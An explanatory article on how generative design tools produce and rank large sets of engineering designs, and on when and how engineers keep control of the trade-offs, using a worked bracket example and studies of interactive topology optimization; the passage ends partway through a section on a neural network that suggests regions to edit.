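# Human oversight of generative design tools that produce and rank very large sets of engineering designs

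## How design tools generate and rank thousands of options

In generative design, software produces candidate designs, while people set the problem and pick the result. An engineer who needs a bracket specifies where the bolts go, what load the part must carry and which materials are acceptable. The software returns anywhere from a handful to many thousands of shapes, with an estimate of how each would perform. Engineers use these tools to design brackets, engine parts, car bodies, circuit boards and computer chip layouts.

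The architect William Mitchell proposed generative design for buildings in 1975, but hardly anyone took it up for two decades. In *Are generative design tools creative?*, Peckham, Hicks and Goudswaard (2024) count 80 publications that used the phrase in 2017 and 288 in 2022. They link the growth to cloud computing and to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), which can make complicated shapes. They note that the field has no agreed definition of generative design. Theirs covers any computational approach that uses algorithms to generate designs. Others, including the software company Autodesk, define it more narrowly, by the input an algorithm needs and the number of designs it produces.

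Most of these tools follow the same stages. The engineer sets variables, objectives and constraints. A generator proposes designs, and a simulator or a fast approximation of one scores them. A ranking method then orders the designs, and a dashboard (a screen of plots, tables, filters and pictures) shows them to a person, who chooses. Often the person dislikes the results, changes the problem and starts again.

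### Setting the problem

Variables are the features of a design that the software may change, such as the thickness of a plate, the position of a rib or the choice of alloy. Each variable has a permitted range, and the design space is the set of all designs that these ranges allow. It grows quickly as variables are added, and six variables with ten possible values each give a million combinations. An objective is a quantity to minimise or maximise, such as mass or stiffness. A constraint is a limit that a design must meet to be considered, such as a minimum wall thickness of two millimetres.

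A person has more control when defining the design space, objectives and constraints than at any later stage. The results never include designs outside that space, and the scores don't reflect qualities that are missing from both the objectives and the constraints.

For a long time, software could not define the problem that a design was meant to solve. Peckham and colleagues reviewed fifteen design tools and methods, eleven of them computational, including Autodesk's Fusion 360, Dassault Systèmes' CATIA and Siemens NX. They sorted them by the stage of the design process each serves and found none that could identify the problem on its own. ChatGPT came closest. When told that a door was closed and the user needed something on the other side, it suggested solutions such as a key, but a person had to state the problem first. The specialist engineering tools came in much later in the process.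 In Amesim, a Siemens program for machines that combine several kinds of physics, an engineer picks components from a library and connects them, and the algorithm then searches only for the best parameters for that arrangement.

Vague goals also cause problems. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov warned against asking a model for the best chip without formally and unambiguously specifying what "best" means. He said the model will produce something, but the engineer will then find one unwanted property after another.

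### Generating candidates

Four families of generator matter here, and they differ in how many designs they naturally yield.

In topology optimization, the software divides a block of material into small cells. It computes the stress in each cell under the given loads, removes material where stress is low, adds it back where stress is high, and repeats until the shape barely changes. Each run normally produces one shape, so an engineer who wants a hundred shapes runs it with a hundred different settings. Some versions let a person intervene during a run.

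Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs. In each round, it scores them all, discards the poor ones, and makes new ones by mixing and slightly altering the survivors. After enough rounds, the population holds many good designs that differ from one another, so this method is well suited to producing large ranked sets. Ranking is used during generation as well as afterward, because it determines which designs survive each round.

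A generative neural network learns from existing designs and then produces new ones, sometimes to meet a specified requirement. In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) mention models that produce airfoils, the cross-sections of wings, with a requested ratio of lift to drag. Once trained, such a network can generate another thousand candidates with very little computation.

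A language-model agent works from a written brief, operating drawing and simulation software much as an engineer would, then inspecting and revising the result. Some systems combine this with evolutionary search. ArchAgent, by Borivoje Nikolić, Sagar Karandikar and colleagues at Berkeley, uses a language model to write and rewrite cache replacement policies, the rules for which data a processor drops from its fast memory. Tom's Hardware reported that ArchAgent took two days to find a policy that beat the previous best by 5.3% in processor speed on recorded Google workloads. On an older and much more heavily studied benchmark, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. People stayed involved while it ran. Karandikar said the researchers supplied new ideas and guided the model, which did the finer development.

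One argument for generating thousands of options is that people search narrowly. Nikolić observed that engineers who move a circuit to a new manufacturing process tend to assume that the old arrangement is still close to the best one. Peckham and colleagues make a similar case for optimizers, which start without a preconceived answer and are limited only by the nature of their algorithm. They exclude models that learned from human work, which have probably absorbed human habits. A good share of the tools now in use learned this way.

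### Scoring them

A score estimates how a candidate would perform on each objective. The usual way to score a bracket is finite element analysis, which divides the part into small pieces and calculates how each one deforms under load. Such simulations are slow because they solve partial differential equations. If one simulation takes an hour, a million candidates would take one computer 114 years.

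Design tools therefore replace the slow simulation with a surrogate model, a fast approximation that is often a trained neural network. At one second per design, evaluating a million designs takes under twelve days. The London company PhysicsX sells software of this kind and says that it does in seconds what usually takes hours or days. *PhysicsX reels in $300M to speed up hardware design with AI* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that the method uses a "neural operator", which skips some of the steps in solving an equation by reusing the results of similar equations solved earlier. The training examples therefore matter a great deal. For its car models, PhysicsX generates them automatically as variations on 260 baseline vehicles that its staff selected.

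A more recent surrogate, Crashtral, simulates car crashes, which are harder to model because metal buckles, folds, touches other metal and breaks within a fraction of a second, and each event affects the rest. The French company Mistral launched it on December 3, 2026, after training it on petabytes of simulation data. According to Dotson (2026), in *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*, the company intends it to narrow down which designs to pursue, so that engineers run fewer long simulations before they build and crash a prototype. Johannes Brandstetter of Mistral estimates that crash simulation takes roughly 30% of the time between a car's first design and its production, and that faster simulation could cut a three-year development cycle to two years. Brandstetter also cautioned that a model good at vehicle collisions may be of little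 use for aircraft or semiconductors.

The long simulation and the physical crash test are high-fidelity checks, meaning they are slower and more trustworthy. A person decides which designs get one. This decision matters because a surrogate's errors affect the ranking, so a design that scores badly by mistake may never get a high-fidelity check.

### Putting them in order

Software can rank designs on one objective by sorting them, but with two or more it needs a rule for comparing, for example, a light, flexible part with a heavy, stiff one. Five brackets with invented figures will illustrate the common rules. The goal is to minimize both mass and deflection (how far the bracket bends under its load).

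| Bracket | Mass (kg) | Deflection (mm) | Non-dominated set | Weighted sum, equal weights (lower is better) | TOPSIS closeness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

One bracket *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If every objective *f* is to be minimized, *x* dominates *y* when *f*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *f*ᵢ(*y*) for every *i* and *f*ⱼ(*x*) < *f*ⱼ(*y*) for some *j*. B dominates E because it is lighter and bends less. C also dominates E, so an engineer who cares only about mass and deflection has no reason to build E.

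None of the other four designs dominates another, because mass rises and deflection falls at every step from A to B to C to D. These four make up the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design dominates. Moving from one design on the front to another improves one objective but worsens another. Choosing among them is therefore a trade-off decision about how much of one objective to give up for the other, which the mass and deflection figures alone cannot determine.

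*Non-dominated sorting* extends the idea to rank every design. The software finds the Pareto front, sets those designs aside as set 1, finds the front of the remaining designs as set 2, and continues until none are left. For the five brackets, this puts A, B, C and D in the first set and E alone in the second. Nandy and colleagues sorted 381 brackets that engineers had submitted to a General Electric contest for a jet engine part. Sorting by mass and maximum displacement produced 21 sets, with a median of 19 designs in each. Adding manufacturing time as a third objective reduced the number of sets to 11 and increased the size of the largest from 38 designs to 88.

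This loss of order happens generally as objectives are added, because each one gives a design another way to be better than its rivals, so fewer designs dominate others and more of them tie. An engineer who adds cost, noise and repairability may find that a large part of the catalogue sits in set 1. Nandy and colleagues also point out that their ranking compares only the designs that people submitted. A place in set 1 means that nothing else in the collection is better all round, but a better bracket may lie in a part of the design space that nobody explored.

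To get an order within the front, most tools combine the objectives into a single number. The *weighted sum* is the simplest way. Kilograms and millimetres do not add, so the software first rescales each objective, commonly so that the best value in the collection becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1:

rescaled value = (value − best) / (worst − best)

score = *w*₁ × rescaled mass + *w*₂ × rescaled deflection

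The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1 and set how much each objective counts. Bracket B has a rescaled mass of 0.20 and a rescaled deflection of 0.45, so with equal weights it scores 0.33. C ranks second with 0.34, and a slight shift of weight towards deflection would put it first.

If all the weights are positive, a dominated design can never rank first by weighted sum. Some designs on the front can't either. Suppose a sixth bracket weighs 0.50 kg and bends 0.58 mm. No other bracket dominates it, since B bends more and C weighs more. But it doesn't rank first under any weights, because whenever it scores better than B, it scores worse than C. Designs like this lie in a concave part of the front, and an engineer who explores only by changing the weights will never see one at the top of the list.

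TOPSIS, the "technique for order of preference by similarity to ideal solution", which Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon introduced in 1981, ranks by distance. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide each value by the square root of the sum of the squares in its column, which removes the units.
2. Multiply each column by its weight.
3. Form an ideal design from the best value in each column and a worst design from the worst values. For the brackets these are 0.30 kg with 0.35 mm, and 0.80 kg with 0.90 mm. Neither needs to exist.
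4. Measure each design's straight-line distance to the ideal, *d*⁺, and to the worst, *d*⁻.
5. Compute the closeness, *d*⁻ / (*d*⁺ + *d*⁻), which is 1 for a design at the ideal and 0 for one at the worst, and sort by it.

B's distances are 0.195 and 0.385 before weighting (equal weights cancel out of the ratio), so its closeness is 0.385 / 0.580, or 0.66. Here TOPSIS and the weighted sum agree on the top designs and the bottom one. The only difference is that TOPSIS ranks A slightly above D, while the weighted sum ties them.

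With both methods, a good result on one objective can make up for a bad result on another. If bending beyond a certain amount is unsafe, that limit should be a constraint rather than a weighted objective.

The weighted sum and TOPSIS also share a less obvious weakness. Both rescale every value by reference to the other designs in the collection, so the order of two designs can depend on a third. Suppose the engineer deletes A because 0.90 mm is too much deflection. B, C and the equal weights are unchanged, but the worst deflection in the collection is now 0.70 mm instead of 0.90, which makes B's 0.60 mm compare poorly, and the best mass is now B's 0.40 kg. The recomputed weighted sum is 0.33 for C and 0.36 for B, so C moves into first place. It also moves into first place under TOPSIS. Decision theorists call this *rank reversal*. The Pareto front shows no such effect in this case, since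 B, C and D stay on it. Anyone who filters a list and then takes the top entry should know whether the software recalculated the scores afterward. Rescaling against fixed reference values set before the search prevents the problem in the weighted sum.

### Showing and choosing

The dashboard usually includes a scatter plot with one objective on each axis, where the Pareto front appears as the lower-left edge of the points. Tables, sliders that hide designs above a certain mass or price, and pictures of the parts surround the plot. In their experiments, Nandy and colleagues gave engineers a three-dimensional model of each bracket to rotate and enlarge, a coloured map of how it deforms under load, graphs of its mass and displacement, and a suggestion of which of two brackets was better.

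The engineer uses the dashboard to cut the collection down to a shortlist of a few designs to examine individually, then orders high-fidelity checks on those and picks one. Nandy and colleagues say the engineer typically makes the final choice. At this point, the engineer can still reject the top-ranked design, bring back one that a filter removed, or conclude that the whole collection addresses the wrong problem and revisit the variables.

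### Many designs or one

By late 2026 some of the most capable tools no longer hand over a ranked collection. They return a single finished design.

OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* (November 3, 2026) describes how the company's models help engineers design, simulate and build products, across mechanical and electrical engineering and whole systems. Its main demonstration is a small device for talking to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the details of the project. OpenAI wanted to find out whether its GPT-6 Astra model could create a device without anyone editing the design directly. The model worked out the functional requirements, styled and designed the enclosure, selected the electronic components, laid out the circuit board to fit inside, and wrote the software. Two employees ran the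 project alongside their other work and had a design in under a week, and a contract manufacturer delivered a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

So software now does some of the problem-setting that Peckham and colleagues found missing in 2024. People still had to review and revise the device several times before it would be fit for production, because the model had not always allowed for the manufacturer's capabilities, tolerances (the permitted deviations in a part's dimensions) or assembly details. An experienced production engineer would have listed these constraints at the start. Newer models may need less of this correction. On BenchCAD 2.0, a benchmark that tests whether a model can rebuild three-dimensional parts and assemblies and identify the connections on a circuit board, 凤凰网 reports average scores of 0.594 for Astra and 0.875 for a later internal OpenAI model.

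Circuit board design is a plainer case of a tool returning a single answer. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) describes OpenAI's claim that the model Astra can lay out a board in KiCad, a free board-design program. According to OpenAI, a person supplies the schematic, which shows what connects to what, and Astra returns one board with every copper track in place, in principle ready for the factory. Posch asks whether this works outside controlled conditions, where most earlier automatic routers disappointed.

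Chip-design optimizers fall in between. They test and score many candidates internally, and the team carries one layout forward. DSO.ai, from the design-software company Synopsys, has passed 100 production tape-outs (finished chip designs sent to the factory). Synopsys reports that customers became more than three times as productive and cut power consumption by up to 25%. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, which learns by trial and reward to arrange a chip's blocks, has contributed layouts to three generations of Google's AI processors. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had optimized circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, and had improved designs for open RISC-V processor cores. OpenAI is applying the same approach to AMD's hardware.

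The number of designs a tool returns affects what the person approving the result can see. A ranked set shows the trade-off between designs, even if it contains too many for an engineer to review easily. When a tool returns one design, the trade-off has already been settled by the weights, the wording of the brief or the model's default assumptions, and the output shows little of how. An engineer who receives only bracket C cannot see from it that B would save 0.15 kg for another 0.15 mm of bending. Running the tool again with different priorities reveals alternatives like B, but only if someone thinks to do it.

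## Deciding which trade-offs the engineer keeps

Someone has to decide how much extra mass a stiffer bracket is worth. An engineer can decide this before the software starts searching, while it runs or after it finishes, or leave it to the tool's default settings. The choice affects which bracket the company builds, even when every simulation is accurate.

### What a weight commits the engineer to

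Take brackets A to D, the four on the Pareto front, and rescale their mass and deflection as before. Let *w* be the weight on mass, which leaves 1 − *w* for deflection. The lowest score wins:

- A: 1 − *w*
- B: 0.200*w* + 0.455(1 − *w*)
- C: 0.500*w* + 0.182(1 − *w*)
- D: *w*

Setting the scores of neighbouring brackets equal gives the weights at which the winner changes.

| Weight on mass, *w* | Winner | Extra mass the engineer would accept to remove 0.1 mm of bending |
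|---|---|---|
| below 0.27 | D | more than 250 g |
| 0.27 to 0.48 | C | 100 to 250 g |
| 0.48 to 0.73 | B | 33 to 100 g |
| above 0.73 | A | less than 33 g |

The last column expresses the weight as an exchange rate between mass and deflection. Going from B to C adds 0.15 kg and reduces deflection by 0.15 mm, or 100 g for each tenth of a millimetre. An engineer who would accept more than 100 g of added mass for that reduction should prefer C to B. How much mass to accept is a much easier question than "what percentage of the decision is mass?", which has no definite meaning until someone says which masses and deflections are being compared.

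The exchange rate also explains why deleting A moved C ahead of B in the earlier example. With A in the collection, equal weights meant 91 g per tenth of a millimetre. Deleting A shrank the ranges, so the same equal weights meant 114 g. The order of B and C switches at 100 g, so C moved ahead even though nobody's preferences had changed.

The choice of units can cause the same problem. *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) gives the example of an analyst comparing two jobs, with a weight of 0.6 on growth opportunities and 0.4 on salary. Job A scores 15 for growth and pays €50,000, while job B scores 20 and pays €45,000. A wins by 20,009 to 18,012 if salaries are entered in euros, but B wins by 30 to 29 if they are entered in thousands of euros. Rescaling removes this problem, but someone has to remember to do it. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for catching mistakes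 in optimization problems written by language models, has a category for weights that are arbitrary or that ignore differences of scale.

The right *w* depends on what the bracket is for, so the engineer can't find it by simulation. Finite element analysis can predict how far B bends, but not how much a tenth of a millimetre matters. Some ranking methods seem to remove the need to choose *w* by computing weights from the table of results. *Selected multi-criteria decision-making methods and their applications to product and system design* (2024) calls them "objective weighting methods", because they take no input from a person. The entropy method, for example, gives more weight to an objective whose values are spread more unevenly across the designs. For A to D it puts a weight of 0.51 on mass, which ranks B first, and it would give the same weight whether the bracket was for a satellite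 or a bookshelf.

### Before, after or during the search

The survey *MCDM, EMO and Hybrid Approaches* (2022) sorts optimization methods by when a person states preferences.

To state preferences beforehand, the engineer gives the software a single quantity to maximize, using either weights or a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome by how much the person wants it. This suits decisions that recur often under stable priorities, and searches in which simulations take too much computation to explore widely. But the engineer must decide how much of one goal to give up for another before seeing what is possible. The survey calls the approach highly error-prone, because a slight misstatement at the start can lead to an entirely different solution. In the earlier bracket example, moving *w* from 0.47 to 0.49 replaces C with B. A weighted sum can also miss some designs whatever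 the weights, as *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) confirms. The sixth bracket is one such design.

Even people willing to give numerical weights may struggle to interpret them. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) draws on experience at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, where software assigns couriers to orders. Units, scales and nonlinear trade-offs affect how a weight changes the final decision, so tuning the weights can take many resource-intensive runs and still not produce what the person wanted.

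An engineer who chooses afterwards avoids this. The engineer specifies only the objectives and whether to raise or lower each one, the software maps the Pareto front, and the engineer picks a design from it. Most of the work is in that final choice. With two or three objectives the engineer can look at a plot, but a front with six has no simple picture and may contain thousands of designs. The 2022 survey criticizes researchers for spending years producing complete fronts while largely ignoring how anyone would choose from them.

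Mapping the whole front can give a better result even when the engineer already knows the weights. In *The Weights can be Harmful*, Chen and Li (2022) sampled 29 software engineering papers in which weights were available and found that in 25 of them the researchers built the weights into the search. They also compared the two approaches on 38 software systems and projects, running searches aimed at given weights and searches that mapped the front and applied the same weights only at the end. With enough computing time, mapping the front first gave a significantly better result in up to 77% of cases.

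Chen and Li attribute this to the weighted search discarding useful intermediate designs. Partway through a search, a candidate can have a poor total score and still be close to an excellent design. A weighted search tends to drop it, while a search for the front keeps it as long as no other candidate dominates it. The weighted search reached a decent result sooner, and Chen and Li recommend it when computing time is short. For some of their problems, a sufficient search took seconds, but a team that waits an hour for each crash simulation may well be better off with a weighted search.

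The remaining option is to state preferences during the search. The engineer reacts to early results, and the software adjusts the search in response. This suits an engineer who has only a rough idea of how much of one objective to give up for another and lacks the resources to simulate the whole Pareto front. However, the engineer has to give feedback repeatedly and keep it reasonably consistent from one round to the next.

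### Reasons to keep the trade-off

Some weights express a judgement about whose interests count. A car company may have to balance the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians. A simulation can estimate injuries to both groups, but it can't determine how many injuries to one should offset an injury to the other. If the company uses a tool's default weights, it has still made that judgement, possibly without anyone there noticing.

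Requirements are also incomplete. An engineer looking at a finished shape may realize that a screwdriver won't fit between two ribs, or that the workshop can't hold the necessary tolerance. OpenAI's hardware project had a similar problem when its model neglected some manufacturing limits. An engineer choosing from several designs can act on knowledge missing from the problem statement, while an engineer given only one can only reject it and run the tool again.

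Engineers may not know what they want until they see what they would have to give up to get it. Richard Balling made this argument in 1999 under the name *design by shopping*. According to *Design Space Visualization for Efficiency in Knowledge Discovery* (Abi Akle, Yannou and Minel, 2017), Balling observed that the standard procedure of formulating a problem, building models and running an optimizer left designers unsatisfied. Like shoppers, they wanted to learn about the alternatives before deciding, including what was feasible and what each improvement would require them to sacrifice.

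The brackets show why this is reasonable. An engineer who believes that stiffness matters most might set *w* at 0.20 and receive only D, with no other brackets to compare it with. An engineer looking at all four would see that the first 100 g, from A to B, removes 0.30 mm of bending, while the last 250 g, from C to D, removes only 0.10 mm. Many engineers would then decide that they wanted less stiffness than they had thought.

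However, a change of mind after seeing designs isn't always a result of learning. The 2022 survey lists anchoring, in which the first options a person sees bias later preferences, among the field's unsolved problems. An engineer who moves from D to C may have learned that D's trade-off was a poor one, or may simply have seen C first. The choice alone doesn't show which happened, so it helps to ask how much of one objective the engineer would give up for another, and to check whether they apply the same rate to other pairs of designs.

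### Reasons to hand it over

George Hazelrigg made the best-known argument for formal calculation in the 1990s, when he set out *decision-based design*. Hazelrigg treats engineering design as decision-making under uncertainty and argues that the producer should choose the design with the highest expected utility. Hulse, Hoyle and Tumer (2019) describe the usual calculation in *Ethics and Strategy in Decision-Based Design Frameworks*. A product's attributes and price determine how many customers buy it, sales revenue minus costs gives the profit, and utility depends on the profit and on how much risk the designer is willing to take.

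On this view, the exchange rate between mass and stiffness can be calculated. Suppose, with invented figures, that each kilogram saved on an aircraft bracket is worth €300 to the manufacturer and each extra millimetre of bending costs €450 in maintenance. Preventing a tenth of a millimetre of bending is then worth €45, the same as saving 150 g, and C is the best choice. The company still has to decide to pursue profit, but once it has, an engineer's preference for B is irrelevant.

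Known weaknesses in human judgement give this position some support. Besides anchoring, the 2022 survey notes that people may misstate their preferences, contradict themselves or be unable to compare two options. It adds that designers of interactive methods often assume a person can keep answering questions indefinitely, though people get tired. People also favour what they know, like the chip engineers mentioned earlier who stay close to an old circuit arrangement. A formula gives consistent answers, and a colleague can read it and object to a particular number.

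Hazelrigg also made an argument about groups, based on Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. In the standard illustration, three engineers rank brackets A, B and C. If one ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Hazelrigg proposed maximizing the producer's utility alone instead of combining everyone's preferences.

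Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering design. Its reach is limited because it concerns rankings. An engineer who will accept 100 g for a tenth of a millimetre has given more information than a ranking does. A team can average these exchange rates in a way that it can't average rankings, provided its members agree that their numbers are comparable.

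There has been the same dispute over Pugh Controlled Convergence, a selection method named after the engineer Stuart Pugh. A team compares each concept with a reference concept, criterion by criterion, and marks it better, worse or the same. It then drops weak concepts, improves others and repeats the comparison. In *Pugh Controlled Convergence and Social Choice Theory*, Nicholson and Collopy (2019) checked every possible pattern of rankings for various numbers of concepts and criteria. In about a third of cases for a typical application, the selected concept either depended on the arbitrary choice of reference or was wrong.

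Defenders of the method answer that the marks are meant to guide a discussion, during which teams often invent a better concept. A calculation over a fixed list of concepts leaves that benefit out. Nicholson and Collopy see merit in the repeated rounds. Their figure of one-third is a share of possible ranking patterns, which may differ from the patterns that real projects produce. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose a concept by its marks alone.

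Hulse and colleagues object to decision-based design for different reasons. They consider its basic axioms generally defensible, and an improvement on less consistent methods, but they doubt that maximizing the producer's utility is enough to make a design ethical. Customers sometimes buy products that harm them, pollution may cost the producer nothing, and laws and contracts impose requirements that a designer may not trade away for any amount of profit. The remedies they propose mostly keep the calculation but include the costs to customers and the environment and treat legal duties as constraints.

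They also weaken the claim that explicit weights make a decision easy to audit, because the person who builds the model can make it produce a decision they have already made. An engineer who wants bracket D, for example, can set *w* = 0.25 and present D as the result of an analysis. Hulse and colleagues recommend recording how each decision traces back to the product's attributes and acknowledging the subjective parts. For the bracket, that would mean recording where the 0.25 came from and that C ranks first when *w* is 0.27 or higher.

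Defenders of utility theory say that part of the trouble comes from misusing it. *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design* lists several misuses, including failing to separate attributes that matter directly from those that matter only through something else. If an airline cares about mass only because it affects fuel cost, a model that weights mass and fuel cost separately counts the same kilogram twice. The remedy is to model value first, then apply the decision-maker's attitude to risk to that value. This is sound advice when everything important can be converted into money or another common measure. A pedestrian's injuries are harder to convert, and the argument for calculation is weakest in such cases.

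### Where designers make these decisions in practice

With commercial tools, designers make the trade-off through many small decisions about the inputs, rather than through one decision that they either keep or give away. For *Generative Design*, Saadi and Yang interviewed six designers from mechanical engineering, industrial design and architecture who had used these tools for four months to more than four years. The designers' projects included car components, a robot chassis, furniture and large building structures.

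All six described much the same cycle, in which they set up the problem, ran the tool and changed the inputs, and they refined the chosen result by hand. One said that a designer ordinarily draws a beam first and works out the connections last, but with a generative tool starts from the connection points and has to model every wall the part must avoid.

One designer went through 37 versions of the inputs before being satisfied. Another stopped at five results because each needed a demanding fluid simulation. Repeated runs taught designers about the problem. One noticed after an early run that the setup had left out some forces. Another found that a single thickness limit was preventing the optimizer from making lighter structures, so that one variable was "driving everything". This supports Balling's argument, though these designers were learning about their constraints as much as their tastes.

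The designers also wanted qualities that the tools couldn't accept as inputs. When asked whether appearance counted in a project, one said "non-officially, yes", but officially no. Designers got the look they wanted indirectly, by adjusting loads, obstacles or the starting shape. Saadi and Yang's conference paper on the same interviews, *Observations on the Implications of Generative Design Tools on Design Process* (2023), quotes a designer who gave parts squarer edges to make them look more resistant, "even if it's not".

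This makes auditing harder than the advocates of explicit weights suggest. Saadi and Yang mention altering forces and even safety factors to influence appearance, and say the effect on performance is unclear. Someone reviewing the inputs later might find a load that nobody expects the part to carry, with no sign that a designer added it for looks. If the tool accepted "prefer symmetrical shapes" as an objective, the record would show the designer's intent more accurately.

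When selecting a design, the designers sometimes deliberately passed over the best-scoring result. One chose a less efficient part because it would be easier to manufacture. Another gave up a large weight saving because the lighter part looked badly made. A third rejected a shape with a suspiciously narrow section because it "didn't match my intuition". The first choice adds information about production, and the second may or may not reflect what the customer wants. The third could be good engineering or discomfort with an unfamiliar shape, and only a high-fidelity check would show which.

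Six interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Saadi and Yang found their first interviewees through their own contacts, then asked them to suggest others, and they relied on what designers recalled and demonstrated. They didn't measure whether the 37 rounds produced a better part than the first five would have. They did find differences by experience, and the experts could often predict what the tool would produce from a given setup and used that knowledge deliberately. Handing the setup to a novice therefore also means losing some control over the trade-off.

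### Dividing the decision

People and the tool can share the decision if people agree on limits and the tool chooses within them. An engineer might allow at most 0.65 mm of bending and ask for the lightest bracket that complies, which is B. Setting the limit decides the trade-off, since tightening it to 0.55 mm makes C the answer. Engineers already work with limits like this, and they are the natural way to handle a legal requirement. The drawback is that a bracket that bends 0.66 mm fails however light it is. That makes sense for a safety rule, but much less sense if someone guessed the number.

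In another arrangement, the tool only removes dominated designs. Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, show that this can discard the best design. They constructed six problems, each with two measured quantities and one or two people, and compared two procedures that used identical preferences. One chose from the Pareto fronts, and the other searched every feasible design. The fronts covered all four combinations of minimizing and maximizing the two quantities, but in some of the problems the most preferred design was on none of these fronts.

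This happens when someone wants a particular value in the middle of a range, or when two people want opposite things and the best compromise lies between them. If the bracket were a flexible mount that should bend by exactly 0.70 mm to absorb vibration, bracket E would meet that requirement, but the filter has already removed it because B dominates it.

Özer and Wolfert don't claim to know how often this occurs in real projects. For the mount, the engineer can easily fix it by replacing "minimize deflection" with "minimize the distance from 0.70 mm", which returns E to the front. More generally, the software can apply the dominance test to each person's satisfaction with a design instead of to raw millimetres and kilograms. The filter then never removes the design with the highest weighted total satisfaction, as long as every weight is positive. But someone has to describe what satisfies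 each person before the filtering starts, which is what Özer and Wolfert ask for.

Engineers can also describe the goal in words and have a language model work out what it implies. The method in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) uses such a description to pick from a large set of finished options. Ceyhan's ParetoChat turns requests into weights and other settings for an optimizer. It translated some requests incorrectly on real courier data, and Ceyhan concludes that users should be able to see and correct the settings. For a bracket, "keep it light but reasonably stiff" could plausibly mean anything from 50 to 150 g per tenth of a millimetre, a range that includes both B and C.

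People seem to want this kind of separation with AI agents in general. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of everyday life and work, distinguished between how much work an agent should do and who should make the consequential decisions. The study suggests letting users delegate the execution and specify when the agent must ask for approval. A design tool could, for example, ask for approval whenever a small change in the weights would change which design ranks first.

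Finally, the engineer can write down the weights before seeing any designs. This protects against anchoring and inventing a justification for a favourite, but it gives up the learning that Balling valued. A team can recover much of that learning by allowing later changes if someone records the reason. The commitment doesn't have to narrow the search, because Chen and Li's procedure maps the whole front and applies the weights at the end.

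The engineer can give a range instead of an exact number. Writing down "between 80 and 120 g for each tenth of a millimetre" rules out A and D, so the software can remove them. B and C remain, and the engineer can use the available time to find out what the extra 0.15 mm of bending would do to the product.

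## Giving preferences while the search is running

An engineer who distrusts a thin strut in a finished design can thicken it by hand, as one designer interviewed by Saadi and Yang did. But the optimizer arranged the rest of the structure around that thin strut, and Ha and Carstensen (2023), in *Human-Informed Topology Optimization*, warn that even small departures from an optimized shape can badly hurt its performance. If the engineer objects while the software is still running, the software can rearrange the rest of the structure to suit the change. This requires the engineer to follow the run, and an early opinion may steer the search away from a better design.

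### Pausing the optimizer

Ha and Carstensen's method starts with an ordinary topology optimization that seeks the stiffest structure from a fixed amount of material. After 50 rounds, when a recognizable shape has appeared, the software stops. "We interrupt the design and ask the user to judge it," Carstensen said in MIT's account of the work. The engineer draws an ellipse around a worrying region and enters a new minimum feature size for it, which limits how thin the material there can be. The software then restarts from an evenly spread block of material and applies the new limit. The engineer can repeat this as often as necessary.

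A filter enforces the minimum size by filling a disc of a set radius wherever the optimizer places material, so nothing thinner than the disc can appear. The engineer changes the radius inside the ellipse, and the optimizer determines how the design changes to meet the new limit. In one test beam, doubling the minimum size around a thin strut made the strut a poor use of material, so the optimizer removed it. In another, the optimizer merged two thin struts into one thick one.

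The most informative example concerns buckling, in which a slender part under compression suddenly bows sideways. The usual stiffness calculation doesn't account for it. Ha and Carstensen compared three designs for a short beam fixed at one end, all using the same amount of material. Compliance measures how much a structure deforms under its load.

| How the design was made | Compliance (lower is stiffer) | Buckling load factor (higher is better) | Time |
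|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer maximizes stiffness only | 11.08 | 0.004 | not given |
| Engineer also thickens the compressed strut | 18.86 | 0.01 | 20 minutes |
| Optimizer maximizes the buckling load directly | 11.32 | 0.02 | 420 minutes |

The engineer's intervention at least doubled the buckling load in 20 minutes on a laptop, but it raised compliance by 70%. Direct optimization gave a fivefold gain in buckling load with only 2% more compliance, so its design was better on both measures. Ha and Carstensen therefore recommend direct optimization to anyone with the computing power and the training to set it up. They intend their method for people without these resources, such as small workshops and engineers in the field.

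Two percentages in the paper's text don't match its plots. Marking four regions instead of one raised compliance by 30.9% according to the text, but by 17% according to the plotted values, 64.9 and 75.9. Rounding an inner corner cut the peak stress by 10.8% according to the text, but by 25% according to the plotted values.

All these results come from worked examples, not from trials with outside engineers. Ha and Carstensen found it hard to pick a region that improved a complex structure, and they warn that poor input can make a design worse. They suggest showing the engineer the stresses or the buckling shape during the pause.

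### A network that suggests where to intervene

Finding the right region can take several attempts, so the MIT group added a neural network that proposes one. *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures* (Ha, Alam and colleagues, 2026) calls the system HiTopAI and describes the network as a model of human preference. But the network wasn't trained on human preferences, because nobody had collected a dataset of regions that engineers marked.

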